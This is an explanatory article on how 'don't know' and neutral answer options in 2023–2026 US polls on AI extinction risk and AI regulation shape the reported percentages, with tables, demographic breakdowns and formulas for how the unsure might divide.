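# How "don't know" and neutral answer options change polls on AI risk

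## What are "don't know" and neutral options, and how do AI polls use them?

A "don't know" option is an answer such as "don't know", "not sure" or "no opinion" that a pollster offers alongside the answers that take a side. A middle option is an answer between the sides, such as "neither support nor oppose". Pollsters in the United States now regularly ask people whether they fear that artificial intelligence could end humanity and whether the government should restrict the most powerful AI systems. Some of these questions include one of the two options, some include both and some include neither. The reported percentages depend partly on that choice.

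Two polls from 2026 illustrate the problem. Around the start of April, YouGov (2026), which surveys members of its own online panel, asked 1,099 American citizens how concerned they were that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". They could pick one of four grades of concern, from "very" to "not at all", or "Not sure". Eighteen percent picked "Not sure", and 45 percent were very or somewhat concerned. In a poll released on September 30, Quinnipiac University asked adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports four grades of concern and no "not sure". In that poll, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned and 25 percent were not, leaving only about 2 percent unaccounted for.

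The missing option is not the only likely cause of the 28-point gap. "Could potentially threaten" is a weaker claim than "will cause the end", so more people can be expected to worry about it. The polls were also taken about six months apart, and opinion has been shifting. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 percent of liberals are now concerned, up from 42 percent in 2023, while conservatives have hardly moved. Still, nearly a fifth of YouGov's sample took neither side, compared with almost nobody in Quinnipiac's.

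### The answer designs

A pollster can set out the answers to this invented question in at least six ways: "Do you support or oppose a legal limit on how powerful AI systems may become, to reduce the risk of human extinction?"

| Design | What the respondent gets |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | Support / Oppose |
| Volunteered or skipped answers | Support / Oppose, but the interviewer accepts an unprompted "don't know", or the web page accepts a blank |
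| Explicit don't-know option | Support / Oppose / Not sure |
| Full filter | First: "Do you have an opinion on limits to how powerful AI systems may become?" Yes / No. Only people who answer "yes" go on to: Support / Oppose |
| Middle option | Support / Neither support nor oppose / Oppose |
| Leaning follow-up | Support / Oppose / Not sure. People who pick "Not sure" then get: "If you had to choose, which way would you lean?" Toward support / Toward opposition |

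Pollsters can combine these, and many put a middle option and "not sure" on the same menu.

A question that people may skip can look the same on a screen as one that forces a choice, and online the two produce nearly identical results. *Public opinion without opinions* (van de Maat, 2019) reports an experiment from February 2012 in which 5,728 members of a Dutch web panel, split at random into four groups, were asked fourteen questions about their attitudes. In the group that saw "don't know" both in the wording of the question and among the answers, an average of 16 percent gave no substantive answer. In the group that saw it only among the answers, the figure was 14 percent. The third group did not see "don't know" but was told at the start that they could skip any question, and the figure fell to 1 percent. The fourth group had to choose a side to continue. None of the questions concerned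 AI, but the drop from 14 to 1 percent suggests that letting people skip makes little practical difference on the web, because they seldom do so or forget that they can.

In telephone interviews, a person can say "I don't know" without being offered that answer. The survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser used the term "standard question form" for questions where the interviewer does not mention "don't know" but records it if someone says it. Pollsters like this form because it yields as many substantive answers as possible, van de Maat explains. Quinnipiac uses it. Its live interviewers call landlines and cell phones, according to the method note of a July 2026 survey from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), and the March 2026 AI tables from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) end in a column headed "DK/NA", for "don't know" and "no answer". In the September poll, 13 percent offered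 no opinion on whether AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with about 2 percent on human survival. Possibly a scale of concern is easier to answer, because a person with no firm view can choose "somewhat".

The full filter most strongly invites people to abstain because it raises the possibility of having no opinion before they see the question. The leaning follow-up discourages abstaining by pressing hesitant people for an answer, as telephone pollsters have long done. Van de Maat left it out of her experiment because it is uncommon in standard web surveys. The published AI results described below include neither a full filter nor a leaning follow-up.

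### Four meanings of "not sure"

People who choose "not sure" on a question about AI and extinction may have quite different things in mind.

Some respondents have no opinion because they had never considered whether AI could end humanity before taking the survey. Others are torn because they find both the warnings and the rebuttals persuasive. Neutral respondents have also considered the question, but they hold a middle position or don't mind much either way. The distinction between torn and neutral matters because pollsters word the middle option differently. YouGov's middle answer on the effects of AI on society is "Neither positive nor negative", which suits someone who expects little to happen. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, uses "Equally positive and negative", according to the spring results in its *AI Topline* (2026). That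 suits someone who expects large effects in both directions, such as a person who thinks AI will cure diseases and destroy jobs. YouGov's middle option would fit that person poorly.

Other respondents are uncertain about a fact. Nobody knows the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and a respondent may hold a definite view that it lies anywhere between one in a thousand and one in three. She has an opinion, perhaps a strong one, and may be worried precisely because she is unsure of the odds. The usual question, "how concerned are you," is harder for her to answer because it mixes how likely the event is with how bad it would be. Someone who puts the chance at 2 percent could reasonably answer "very concerned" because of the stakes, "not very concerned" because of the odds, or "not sure" because she cannot tell which of the two the pollster is asking about.

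All four kinds of people can choose "not sure", and the published figure doesn't show how many of each did. The mix matters because removing people who have no opinion loses little information about what the public thinks, while removing people who are torn or uncertain of the odds loses some of those who have thought hardest about the question.

### What the main pollsters offer

YouGov is the pollster most associated with "not sure". Its spring questionnaire offered that answer on the extinction question, on whether AI needs more or less regulation, and on whether the federal government should block state AI laws. But the question about who should be legally responsible if someone uses AI to produce defamatory content offered only the company, the user, both or neither. YouGov also hosts the results of polls with a different style. In May, CBS News (2026) asked whether AI companies are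 trying to replace human workers with AI, and the answers were "yes" (78 percent) and "no" (22 percent), which total 100 percent.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center offers both a middle option and "not sure" on its central question, the impact of AI on the United States over the next ten years. Every table in its summer results, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has a "Not sure" column that combines "don't know", "not sure" and refusals to answer. The column shows 8 percent on the ten-year question and 1 percent on whether the government has done too little or too much to regulate AI. On building new data centers nearby, where respondents could answer "neither", it shows zero in both the spring and summer waves. Each wave had more than 1,300 people, so a zero almost certainly means that "not sure" was not on the screen. A "Not sure" column in a results table therefore doesn't prove that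 respondents had the option.

Annenberg counts unsure respondents in the total, so its figures are shares of all respondents. If a pollster removes them before calculating percentages, the figures cover only people who gave an opinion, and each side's percentage goes up.

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland gives respondents the least room to express doubt. Its questionnaire for surveys in states and congressional districts, *Common Ground in the Battleground*, covers seven AI proposals, including a government-designed test for new AI programs that make decisions with significant effects on people, a new federal agency for AI, and an international treaty on large-scale AI programs. Respondents could answer only "Favor" or "Oppose". Several items first give a sentence or two of explanation, which is another way to deal with people who know little about a subject,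 but it doesn't help those who are torn.

Pew Research Center (2026) offers different answer options on different questions. In its June 2026 survey, one AI question had the middle answer "Equally concerned and excited" and no "Not sure" option, while another offered "Not sure", which 14 percent chose. Pew's "No answer" category includes web respondents who skipped the question and telephone respondents who refused to answer. When a question doesn't offer "Not sure", the category also includes telephone respondents who answered "I don't know".

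| Pollster | Question | Middle option | "Not sure" on the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, spring 2026 | Concern that AI will end the human race | None | Yes |
| YouGov, spring 2026 | Effects of AI on society | "Neither positive nor negative" | Yes |
| CBS News, May 2026 | Aims of AI companies | None | No |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer 2026 | Impact of AI on the U.S. over ten years | "Equally positive and negative" | Yes |
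| Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer 2026 | New data centers nearby | "Neither" | Almost certainly not |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Concern or excitement about AI | "Equally concerned and excited" | No |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that AI could threaten human survival | None | No |
| Program for Public Consultation | Seven proposals for regulating AI | None | No |

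### Where the dispute comes from

Survey researchers have argued about these options for about sixty years. Much of the argument goes back to *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, a 1964 essay by Philip Converse, a political scientist at the University of Michigan. Converse compared the answers that the same Americans gave to the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the ten expected if everyone had answered at random. This happened even though interviewers had told people that nobody expected them to have an opinion on everything. Converse concluded that a large part of the public had no real view on many of the issues and was making up answers on the spot. Such answers came to be called nonattitudes, and the obvious remedy seemed to be giving people an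 easy way to say they had no opinion.

Annenberg has since done something close to Converse's test with AI. It interviewed 1,241 people in both the spring and the summer of 2026 and correlated their answers, where 1 means a perfect match between the waves and 0 means no relation. The ten-year impact question scored 0.64, about as stable as reports of how often people use AI (0.66), so these answers contain a good deal more than noise. However, the 0.64 covers only 1,089 of the 1,241 people, presumably because it excludes anyone who answered "not sure" in either wave. Annenberg also did not ask about extinction, on which people may well have less developed views.

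The reply to Converse's remedy came mainly from the psychologist Jon Krosnick, who in 1991 applied the idea of satisficing to surveys. Answering a question properly means understanding it, searching memory, forming a judgment and matching that judgment to the options. A tired or bored respondent will take any acceptable answer that avoids this work, and "don't know" is about the easiest. If Krosnick is right, many of the 18 percent who told YouGov they were not sure about AI and extinction did have some level of worry, and would have reported it if that option had not been offered. Converse's account implies that the same people, given Quinnipiac's options, would have picked a level of concern more or less at random.

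## How many people answer "not sure" about AI risk, and who are they?

In three waves of YouGov's extinction question between 2023 and 2026, 11 to 18 percent of Americans chose "Not sure", with the highest share in the most recent wave. On other AI questions, the share ranges from almost none to nearly half, depending on the subject and on whether the pollster shows the option. People without a college degree, people on low incomes, political independents and people who don't use AI choose it more often. But no group is mostly unsure, and even among people without a degree, nearly four in five told YouGov how concerned they were.

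### The extinction question since 2023

YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are about AI ending the human race at least seven times since April 2023. The table shows results from six of those polls, in percent. A dash means the poll's write-up doesn't include that figure.

| Wave | Respondents | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Concerned, total | Not very concerned | Not at all concerned | Not sure |
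|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 20,810 | 19 | 27 | 46 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| November 20, 2023 | 1,989 | 18 | 25 | 43 | 24 | 23 | 11 |
| November 27 to December 3, 2024 | 1,110 | – | – | 36 | – | – | – |
| March 2025 | – | – | – | 37 | – | – | – |
| June 27 to 30, 2025 | 1,112 | 16 | 27 | 43 | – | – | – |
| March 31 to April 2, 2026 | 1,099 | 18 | 27 | 45 | 22 | 16 | 18 |

The last figure in each 2023 row should be the unsure share, judging by the order of the answers. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) gives the April results as five percentages in a row, and YouGov presents the November results the same way. In an article later in April 2023, YouGov identified the 19 percent as "very concerned" and the 27 percent as "somewhat concerned". The questionnaire in YouGov's *AI* (2026) lists the remaining answers in the order "not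 very", "not at all" and "not sure". The late 2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs, a trade publication for marketers, and the two 2025 figures come from YouGov (2025).

The seventh wave, later in 2026, showed liberals growing more worried. YouGov's figures for liberals and conservatives do not show the total or the unsure share.

Concern fell ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024 and had almost fully recovered by spring 2026. The unsure share rose from 11 or 13 percent to 18 percent. Sampling error is unlikely to explain that rise, because YouGov gives the 2026 poll a margin of error of 3.8 points, which by the usual formula means about 3 points either way on a figure of 18 percent. Without the unsure figures for 2024 and 2025, this series doesn't show whether the share climbed steadily or jumped.

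The "not sure" share grew mostly as the share of people who were not worried shrank. Between November 2023 and spring 2026, the two unconcerned answers together fell from 47 to 38 percent, while the two concerned answers rose from 43 to 45 percent. Some people who used to dismiss the idea may now be unsure about it. The totals don't follow individuals, though, so they can't confirm this. The same result could occur if some unconcerned people became worried while some worried people became unsure.

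The survey was also longer in 2026. The extinction question was the last of three questions in April 2023, but the last of thirty published questions in 2026, in a survey with 55 more that YouGov did not publish. Tired respondents might choose "Not sure" simply to finish, as Krosnick's theory of satisficing predicts. But fatigue is unlikely to be the full explanation, because shortly before the extinction question YouGov asked how concerned people were about AI replacing human jobs, with the same five answers, and only 8 percent were unsure. The 2023 samples also covered all adults, while the 2026 sample covered only adult citizens, but this difference probably matters little.

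About a month earlier, YouGov asked 2,177 citizens how concerned they were that "a technology" would end the human race, without naming one. Forty-one percent were concerned and 45 percent were not, which leaves about 14 percent unsure. This broader question should attract at least as much concern as the one about AI, since anyone worried about AI ending humanity should also worry about a technology doing so, but concern was four points lower. The gap is small enough to be sampling error, but people answering such questions are probably reacting to the wording more than estimating a probability.

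### How the unsure share depends on the question

YouGov offered "Not sure" on nearly every question in the spring 2026 survey, so its results are useful for seeing how a question's subject affects how many people choose that answer.

| Question in YouGov's spring 2026 survey | Not sure |
|---|---|
| How much AI will affect society | 7% |
| Whether its effects on society will be positive or negative | 8% |
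| Whether AI should be more or less regulated | 11% |
| Whether its effects on your own life will be positive or negative | 12% |
| Whether AI will increase or decrease the number of jobs | 18% |
| Concern that AI will end the human race | 18% |
| Whether AI will become more intelligent than people | 19% |
| Whether some AI systems will develop consciousness | 27% |
| Whom to trust more with decisions about deadly force | 28% |
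| Whether the federal government should block state AI laws | 30% |
| Whether humans could know that an AI is conscious | 46% |

YouGov asked about AI ending humanity and fifteen other possible results of AI using the same scale, from "very concerned" to "not concerned at all" plus "Not sure", so those fifteen are the fairest comparison. Their unsure share ran from 8 percent, for the replacement of jobs, to 19 percent, for the reinforcement of societal biases. For AI ending humanity it was 18 percent, the same as for AI making crime easier. The extinction question is therefore near the top of the range, but people were not uniquely unsure about it.

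YouGov's figures make it doubtful that people are unsure because the question is about the future. YouGov asked how AI compares with human professionals now, and how it will compare in ten years, at 22 abilities such as translating languages, writing legislation and driving cars. For each ability, the unsure shares for the two questions were within four points of each other. On creating software, 23 percent were unsure about now and 22 percent about a decade from now. The unsure share varied more from one ability to another. For example, 13 percent were unsure about AI in customer service today, which many people have dealt with, and 25 percent about AI predicting the stock market, which few have seen.

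A second possible explanation, that some panel members click "Not sure" on everything, seems to account for only a small share of the "Not sure" answers. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), only 2 percent were unsure how technology in general has affected their own lives, compared with 12 percent for AI. If about 2 percent click "Not sure" out of habit, most of the 18 percent who were unsure about extinction were responding to something about the question.

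The Annenberg Public Policy Center found similar results using a probability-based panel, whereas YouGov's members sign themselves up. When Annenberg asked about AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years, 9 percent were unsure in spring 2026 and 8 percent in summer, in line with YouGov's 8 percent on society. When it asked about particular areas with the same answer scale, the unsure share ranged from 7 percent for both jobs and education to 30 percent for competition with China, with household utility costs at 26 percent. Annenberg asked about some of these areas in spring and others in summer.

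The wording probably inflates the "not sure" figure for China. Annenberg asked what type of impact AI would have on "U.S. competition with China", from very positive to very negative, and only 5 percent expected a positive impact. Someone who expects AI to make the rivalry fiercer could call that negative for the world or positive for American effort. Someone who expects China to win would have to decide whether that counts as an impact on the competition at all. Some of the 30 percent who were not sure may have understood the subject but found the question unclear.

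In Annenberg's polling on AI regulation, a third of respondents were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, compared with 1 percent on whether the government has done too little or too much. The first question requires more knowledge of how American government works. But if Annenberg did not show "not sure" as an option on the second, as the 1 percent suggests, the gap is largely due to question design.

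The same problem affects comparisons between pollsters, as their questions about AI and jobs show.

| Pollster and date | Fewer jobs | More jobs | Little or no difference | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, August 2024 | 64% | 5% | 14% | 16% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 71% | 5% | 10% | 14% |
| YouGov, spring 2026 | 64% | 7% | 11% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, April 2025 | 56% | 13% | 24% | 7% |
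| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | 70% | 7% | 18% | 5% |

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) and YouGov both showed respondents a "Not sure" answer, and between 14 and 18 percent chose it. The Quinnipiac University Poll, conducted by telephone, did not offer that answer, and 5 to 7 percent gave no opinion. The three pollsters mostly agree that a large majority expects fewer jobs. Quinnipiac found more people expecting little difference, and some of them may have been unsure and chosen the mildest answer they heard.

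Between Pew's 2024 and 2026 surveys, the share unsure about AI's effect on jobs fell from 16 to 14 percent, while the share expecting fewer jobs rose seven points. The two-point drop could be noise, and the growth in "fewer jobs" came as much from people who had expected little difference as from the unsure. The Pew Research Center's longer series, on whether people feel more concerned or more excited about AI, can't show how the unsure share has changed. It offers no "Not sure" option, and the share giving no answer has been 2 percent or less in all six surveys since 2021.

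Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll adds some support to the idea that a graded scale is easier to answer. About 2 percent gave no answer to each of its graded questions on human survival, the importance of establishing guardrails, and trust in the leaders of AI companies. More people gave no answer to questions with two opposed options, including the one on harm and good in daily life. Five percent had no view on requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, and 12 percent had none on whether humans misusing AI or autonomous AI agents are the greater worry. This evidence is weak because the poll was not designed to test the idea and the questions cover different subjects.

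### The 2018 baseline

In 2018, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, surveyed 2,000 American adults. The survey's *Appendix C* reports "don't know" shares for several questions because the researchers had to check that their experiments did not change how many people declined to answer. This makes the survey one of the more informative sources on people who are unsure.

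GovAI asked people whether they agreed that AI, robots, or AI and robots together should be carefully managed, choosing the term at random for each respondent. Eleven percent answered "don't know" about AI, 10 percent about robots and 13 percent about AI and robots, differences that could be due to chance. GovAI also asked whether AI would create or destroy more jobs, giving different groups no time frame or one of 10, 20 or 50 years. Between 24 and 26 percent of each group did not know. This fits YouGov's finding, from questions about 22 abilities, that distance into the future has little to do with whether people are unsure.

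GovAI compared American answers to the "carefully managed" statement with EU answers to the same statement in the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey. In the United States 12 percent answered "don't know", against 5 percent in the EU. Portugal had the highest share of any member country, at 11 percent, and the Netherlands had 1 percent. About as many people disagreed in the United States (6 percent) as in the EU (7 percent). Agreement was lower in the United States, at 82 percent against 88, almost entirely because more people answered "don't know".

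The seven-point gap in "don't know" answers between Americans and Europeans is at least as likely to come from how the polls were conducted as from Americans being less informed or less decided about AI. Eurobarometer interviewers have traditionally visited people at home and read the questions aloud, and respondents in that setting usually have to volunteer that they don't know. GovAI's respondents answered online and could select "I don't know". In the Dutch web experiment, showing that option made a difference of about 13 points, more than enough to produce a gap of seven.

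GovAI also tested whether a short argument would help people make up their minds. The researchers showed each respondent a nationalist message, a message about the risks of an arms race, a message about common humanity, or no message. They then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. On each question, about 13 percent of every group did not know, including those who saw no message. This suggests that one more fact or argument would not have given most of them an opinion.

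People may have become surer about AI's effect on jobs since 2018. Asked about the next 20 years, 26 percent of respondents in GovAI's 2018 survey said they didn't know, while 16 percent in Pew's 2024 survey were unsure. The questions and samples differ, so the fall might be smaller than it looks. On the extinction question, by contrast, the unsure share has risen since 2023. News and workplace experience since 2018 have probably given people some basis for judging the effect on jobs, but no comparable experience could inform their views on extinction.

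### Who chooses "not sure"

YouGov breaks down its spring 2026 extinction question by the usual demographic groups.

| Group | Not sure | Group | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No college degree | 22% | College degree | 10% |
| Women | 20% | Men | 16% |
| Ages 18 to 29 | 22% | Ages 30 to 44 | 19% |
| Ages 45 to 64 | 16% | Ages 65 and over | 15% |
| Family income under $50,000 | 20% | Income of $100,000 or more | 11% |
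| Independents | 22% | Democrats | 12% |
| Republicans | 17% | White respondents | 16% |
| Black respondents | 22% | Hispanic respondents | 26% |

The clearest gap is by education. People without a degree were more than twice as likely as graduates to be unsure, a difference well outside sampling error. They make up about two-thirds of adult citizens and, judging from how the two groups' results combine into the total, about four-fifths of the unsure. The gaps by income, and between independents and Democrats, are also large enough to take seriously, though income and education overlap heavily and their effects can't be separated using YouGov's tables. The poll included only 141 Black and 156 Hispanic respondents, so the true racial differences could easily be smaller or larger.

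The four-point sex difference on this question would not mean much alone, but it recurs across the survey. Women were more often unsure about AI's effect on their own lives (15 percent, against 9 percent of men), about whether to trust AI with ethical decisions (17 against 9) and about whether humans could know that an AI is conscious (51 against 40). Because the gap is in the same direction across these questions, it is probably real. These tables can't show whether women know less about AI, are more willing to admit that they don't know, or have thought more about the difficulties.

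The pattern by age is less consistent. Young adults were the most unsure about extinction, at 22 percent, but the least unsure about AI's effect on their own lives, at 6 percent compared with 14 percent of people aged 65 and over. Among people over 65, 23 percent didn't know how much AI would affect their lives. In Annenberg's summer survey, the oldest group was again the most unsure about AI's impact on the country, at 12 percent. Perhaps older people find it hard to say what AI will do for them because they use it less, while young people find that easier to answer than a question about human extinction.

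People without a degree are usually about twice as likely as graduates to be unsure, but this was not the case when people were asked whether humans could ever know that an AI is conscious. On that question, 49 percent of graduates were unsure, compared with 44 percent of people without a degree, a difference too small to show that graduates are more doubtful. Philosophers have no agreed answer to the question, so an informed person could reasonably choose "Not sure". Experts also disagree about the extinction question, but graduates did not show the same uncertainty there. Perhaps they took it as a question about their feelings, as its wording invites, and most people can report a feeling without knowing the odds.

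YouGov's tables do not split the extinction question by AI use, so the nearest substitute is Annenberg's question on AI's impact on the country. In summer 2026, 15 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month were unsure, compared with 7 percent of light users and 5 percent of heavy users. In spring, 23 percent of non-users were unsure. The drop could be chance, because Annenberg had only 195 non-users in spring and 253 in summer. Some people may also have moved between groups, since the share reporting no use rose from 16 to 21 percent.

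Nearly half of the non-users said they had heard a little or nothing about AI, so some may have no opinion because they have rarely come across the subject. However, non-users are a minority of the population. Multiplying each group's size by its unsure share suggests that non-users made up about 40 percent of the unsure in summer, and light and heavy users the other 60 percent. Many non-users also had a clear view, with 54 percent expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users.

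The gap in "not sure" answers between heavy AI users and non-users is smaller when a question requires knowledge that using AI doesn't necessarily teach, such as Chinese industrial policy. On competition with China, 40 percent of non-users were unsure, compared with 27 percent of heavy users.

Working in the technology industry is more strongly associated with having an opinion. In YouGov's survey on technology in general, 43 percent of people who had ever worked in the industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race and 51 percent were not, leaving about 6 percent unsure, compared with about 14 percent of the public. In late 2024, according to MarketingProfs, 49 percent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, against 36 percent overall. Part of this gap may exist because people who know a lot are seldom unsure, which would put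 more of them on each side of the question. The higher share of concerned people among them does not by itself mean that learning about AI makes people afraid.

Some people who answer "not sure" may be rushing. In its 2018 survey, GovAI asked respondents to select the applications that use AI, such as translation software, from a list, and compared their answers with how long they took to complete the survey. Among those who took less than the median of 13 minutes, faster respondents selected fewer applications and were more likely to choose "none of the above". GovAI did not run the same analysis on "don't know" answers, so this only suggests that inattention produces non-answers in AI surveys, and it can't be used to estimate how much of YouGov's 18 percent is due to inattention.

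Non-voters also seem more likely to be unsure about extinction. Among people who voted in 2024, 13 percent of Kamala Harris's voters and 16 percent of Donald Trump's were unsure, compared with 18 percent of all respondents. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that about a quarter of the remaining respondents, presumably most of them non-voters, were unsure.

Polls of voters should therefore find fewer unsure people than polls of all adults, even when the answer options are the same. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026, and 27 percent called it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The article does not list the answer options, and the full tables are available only to paying subscribers, so it is unclear whether voters could choose "not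 sure". The article also doesn't show how many of the other 73 percent think extinction is unlikely and how many are unsure.

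## How far could the unsure move the share worried about extinction?

In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 45 percent of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race and 18 percent were unsure. If everyone had to take a side, the concerned share could be anywhere from 45 to 63 percent. It would be a majority if a little over a quarter of the unsure chose "concerned."

### The formulas

Let *s* be the share of all respondents who say they are concerned and *d* the unsure share. Let *q* be the fraction of the unsure who would say "concerned" if they had to pick a side. A forced-choice poll would then report

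forced-choice share = *s* + *d* × *q*

A pollster who removes the unsure and recalculates gets

share of opinion-holders = *s* ÷ (1 − *d*)

The forced-choice formula holds only if people who already gave an opinion would give the same one on a form without "Not sure". This assumption is a reasonable starting point, but removing one answer can change how people read the others.

With *s* at 45 percent and *d* at 18 percent, the result depends entirely on *q*.

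| How the unsure would divide | *q* | Share concerned |
|---|---|---|
| None would say "concerned" | 0% | 45% |
| Just enough for half the public | 28% | 50% |
| Evenly | 50% | 54% |
| Like the people who gave an opinion | 55% | 55% |
| All would say "concerned" | 100% | 63% |

These results are approximate because YouGov rounds each answer to a whole number, and the five published percentages add up to 101. The true concerned share could be as low as 44 percent or as high as 45.5, so the value of *q* that produces a majority could be anywhere from 26 to 34 percent. Rounding also affects the concerned share of opinion-holders, which is 54.9 percent if 45 is divided by 82 (100 minus the unsure) and 54.2 percent if it is divided by 83 (the concerned plus the unconcerned). The survey on technology in general has a similar rounding discrepancy, with 14 percent very concerned, 26 percent somewhat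 concerned and a reported total of 41.

The unsure could move the share anywhere from 45 to 63 percent. That 18-point range is more than twice as wide as the 7.6 points covered by YouGov's sampling margin of error, 3.8 points either way. Pollsters routinely publish the sampling margin, but readers have to work out the range for the unsure themselves.

The lack of a "not sure" option in the Quinnipiac University Poll can explain at most 18 of the 28 points between its result and YouGov's. Even if all of YouGov's unsure respondents had said "concerned", the total would have been ten points below Quinnipiac's 73 percent. If they had divided evenly, the missing option would explain only 9 points. Wording, timing and other differences between the polls must account for the rest.

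### When the unsure can change the majority

On some questions about human extinction, the same side would have a majority however the unsure divided. The table includes two such questions, in which YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens in April 2023 whether humanity was likely to end within a given time from any cause.

| Question | Concerned, or calling it likely | Not sure | Forced-choice range | *q* needed for a majority | Share of opinion-holders |
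|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity will end within 1,000 years (April 2023) | 51% | 19% | 51–70% | Already a majority | 63% |
| AI will end the human race (spring 2026) | 45% | 18% | 45–63% | 28% | 55% |
| A technology will end the human race (early 2026) | 41% | about 14% | 41–55% | about 64% | about 48% |
| Humanity will end within 10 years (April 2023) | 18% | 16% | 18–34% | Impossible | 21% |

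On the two middle questions, whether a majority is concerned depends on how the unsure would divide. Nearly two-thirds of them would have to say "concerned" to produce a majority for "a technology", compared with 28 percent for AI. That gap comes entirely from a four-point difference in the concerned share and a slightly smaller unsure group. So when the concerned share is a little below half, a small shift in it greatly changes how the unsure would have to divide to produce a majority.

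### What removing the unsure assumes

A pollster who writes that 55 percent of people with an opinion are concerned has assumed nothing about the unsure. But if the pollster then describes 55 percent as the share of *Americans* who are concerned, she has assumed that the unsure would divide like everyone else. Setting the two formulas equal shows this:

*s* + *d* × *q* = *s* ÷ (1 − *d*), which gives *q* = *s* ÷ (1 − *d*)

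The two figures match only if unsure people would say "concerned" at the same rate as people who gave an opinion, which is 55 percent for extinction.

Removing the unsure assumes they would divide as opinion-holders do. This is easy to overlook on the extinction question, where opinion-holders are nearly evenly divided and removing the unsure gives almost the same result as splitting them evenly. The assumption matters more on lopsided questions. When YouGov asked in the same survey how concerned people were that AI would make crime easier, 69 percent were concerned and 18 percent were again unsure. Removing the unsure raises the concerned share to 84 percent, while dividing them evenly raises it to 78. A pollster who preferred the larger figure would need some reason to think that about five in six of the unsure are worried about AI and crime.

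The demographic breakdown allows a rough check of the assumption for the extinction question. Among people who gave an opinion, 59 percent of those without a college degree were concerned, compared with 48 percent of graduates. People without a degree make up about four-fifths of the unsure. If the unsure in each group split like the people in that group who gave an opinion, about 57 percent of them would say "concerned", and the forced-choice share would again be 55 percent. The difference in education is therefore no reason to reject the assumption.

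A check of this kind can't show whether unsure people differ from decided people with the same education, and they might well differ. Unsure people who have never thought about AI ending humanity may well say "not very concerned" when pressed, since people seldom worry about things that haven't occurred to them, while those torn between the warnings and the rebuttals could easily settle on "somewhat concerned". The effect on the share worried depends on how many unsure people are in each group.

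Differences between AI users and non-users weakly suggest that *q* could be below 55 percent. In April 2023, YouGov found that 37 percent of people who never used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 63 percent of those who used them somewhat or very often. Non-users are also more often unsure about AI's impact on the country. If unsure people worried only as much as non-users did in 2023, the forced-choice share would be about 52 percent. However, the 37 percent is probably a share of all non-users, including the unsure ones, which would make it too low for this purpose. Attitudes may also have changed, since non-users were more pessimistic about AI's impact than heavy users by 2026.

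The assumption has a larger effect on comparisons between groups than on the national total, because some groups have more unsure people than others.

| Group, spring 2026 | Concerned, all respondents | Forced-choice range | Concerned, opinion-holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No college degree | 46% | 46–68% | 59% |
| College degree | 43% | 43–53% | 48% |
| Democrats | 52% | 52–64% | 59% |
| Independents | 38% | 38–60% | 49% |
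| Republicans | 48% | 48–65% | 58% |

Among all respondents, people without a degree were three points more likely than graduates to be concerned, a gap that could easily be sampling error. With the unsure removed, the gap is 11 points, which is probably too large to be sampling error. It grows because graduates were much more willing to say they were *not* concerned (48 percent, against 32 percent of people without a degree), and that difference affects the concerned share only when the unsure are excluded. Removing the unsure shrinks the party gap from four points to one. A journalist using all respondents could write that most Democrats are worried and most Republicans are not, but with the unsure removed, a majority in both parties is worried. Both party gaps are within sampling error, since each party's figure has a margin of about seven points.

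### The effect on trends

Between April 2023 and spring 2026, the concerned share fell slightly among all respondents and rose slightly among opinion-holders.

| Wave | All respondents | Opinion-holders | Forced-choice range |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | 53% | 46–59% |
| November 2023 | 43% | 48% | 43–54% |
| Spring 2026 | 45% | 55% | 45–63% |

Neither the one-point fall nor the two-point rise among opinion-holders since April 2023 can be distinguished from no change. The April 2023 YouGov poll had 20,810 respondents and a sampling error under one point, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 2026 poll. That poll's margin of error is 3.8 points, or about 4.2 among opinion-holders because removing the unsure leaves a smaller sample. Rounding also affects the comparison, since the April 2023 percentages add up to 99 and the 2026 percentages to 101. Dividing the concerned by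 the concerned plus the unconcerned in each poll reduces the rise among opinion-holders from two points to less than one.

The two measures moved in opposite directions because the unsure share grew from 13 to 18 percent. If it had stayed at 13, the worried share of opinion-holders would have fallen from 53 percent to 52. The growth in "Not sure" answers added about three points to that 52 percent. A reader who saw only the filtered results might conclude that concern had grown, even though the share of all Americans who said they were worried had not.

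The choice of measure matters more when the comparison starts from November 2023. Since then, concern has risen by two points among all respondents, which is well within sampling error. Among opinion-holders, it has risen by more than six points, and the margin of error for that change is roughly five points, assuming that the November YouGov poll lost about as much precision to weighting as the 2026 one. The increase among opinion-holders is only probable, because rounding alone could bring it to just under five points.

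Part of the larger rise may come from people who moved from "not concerned" to "Not sure". They may have become less confident that AI is harmless without becoming worried about it.

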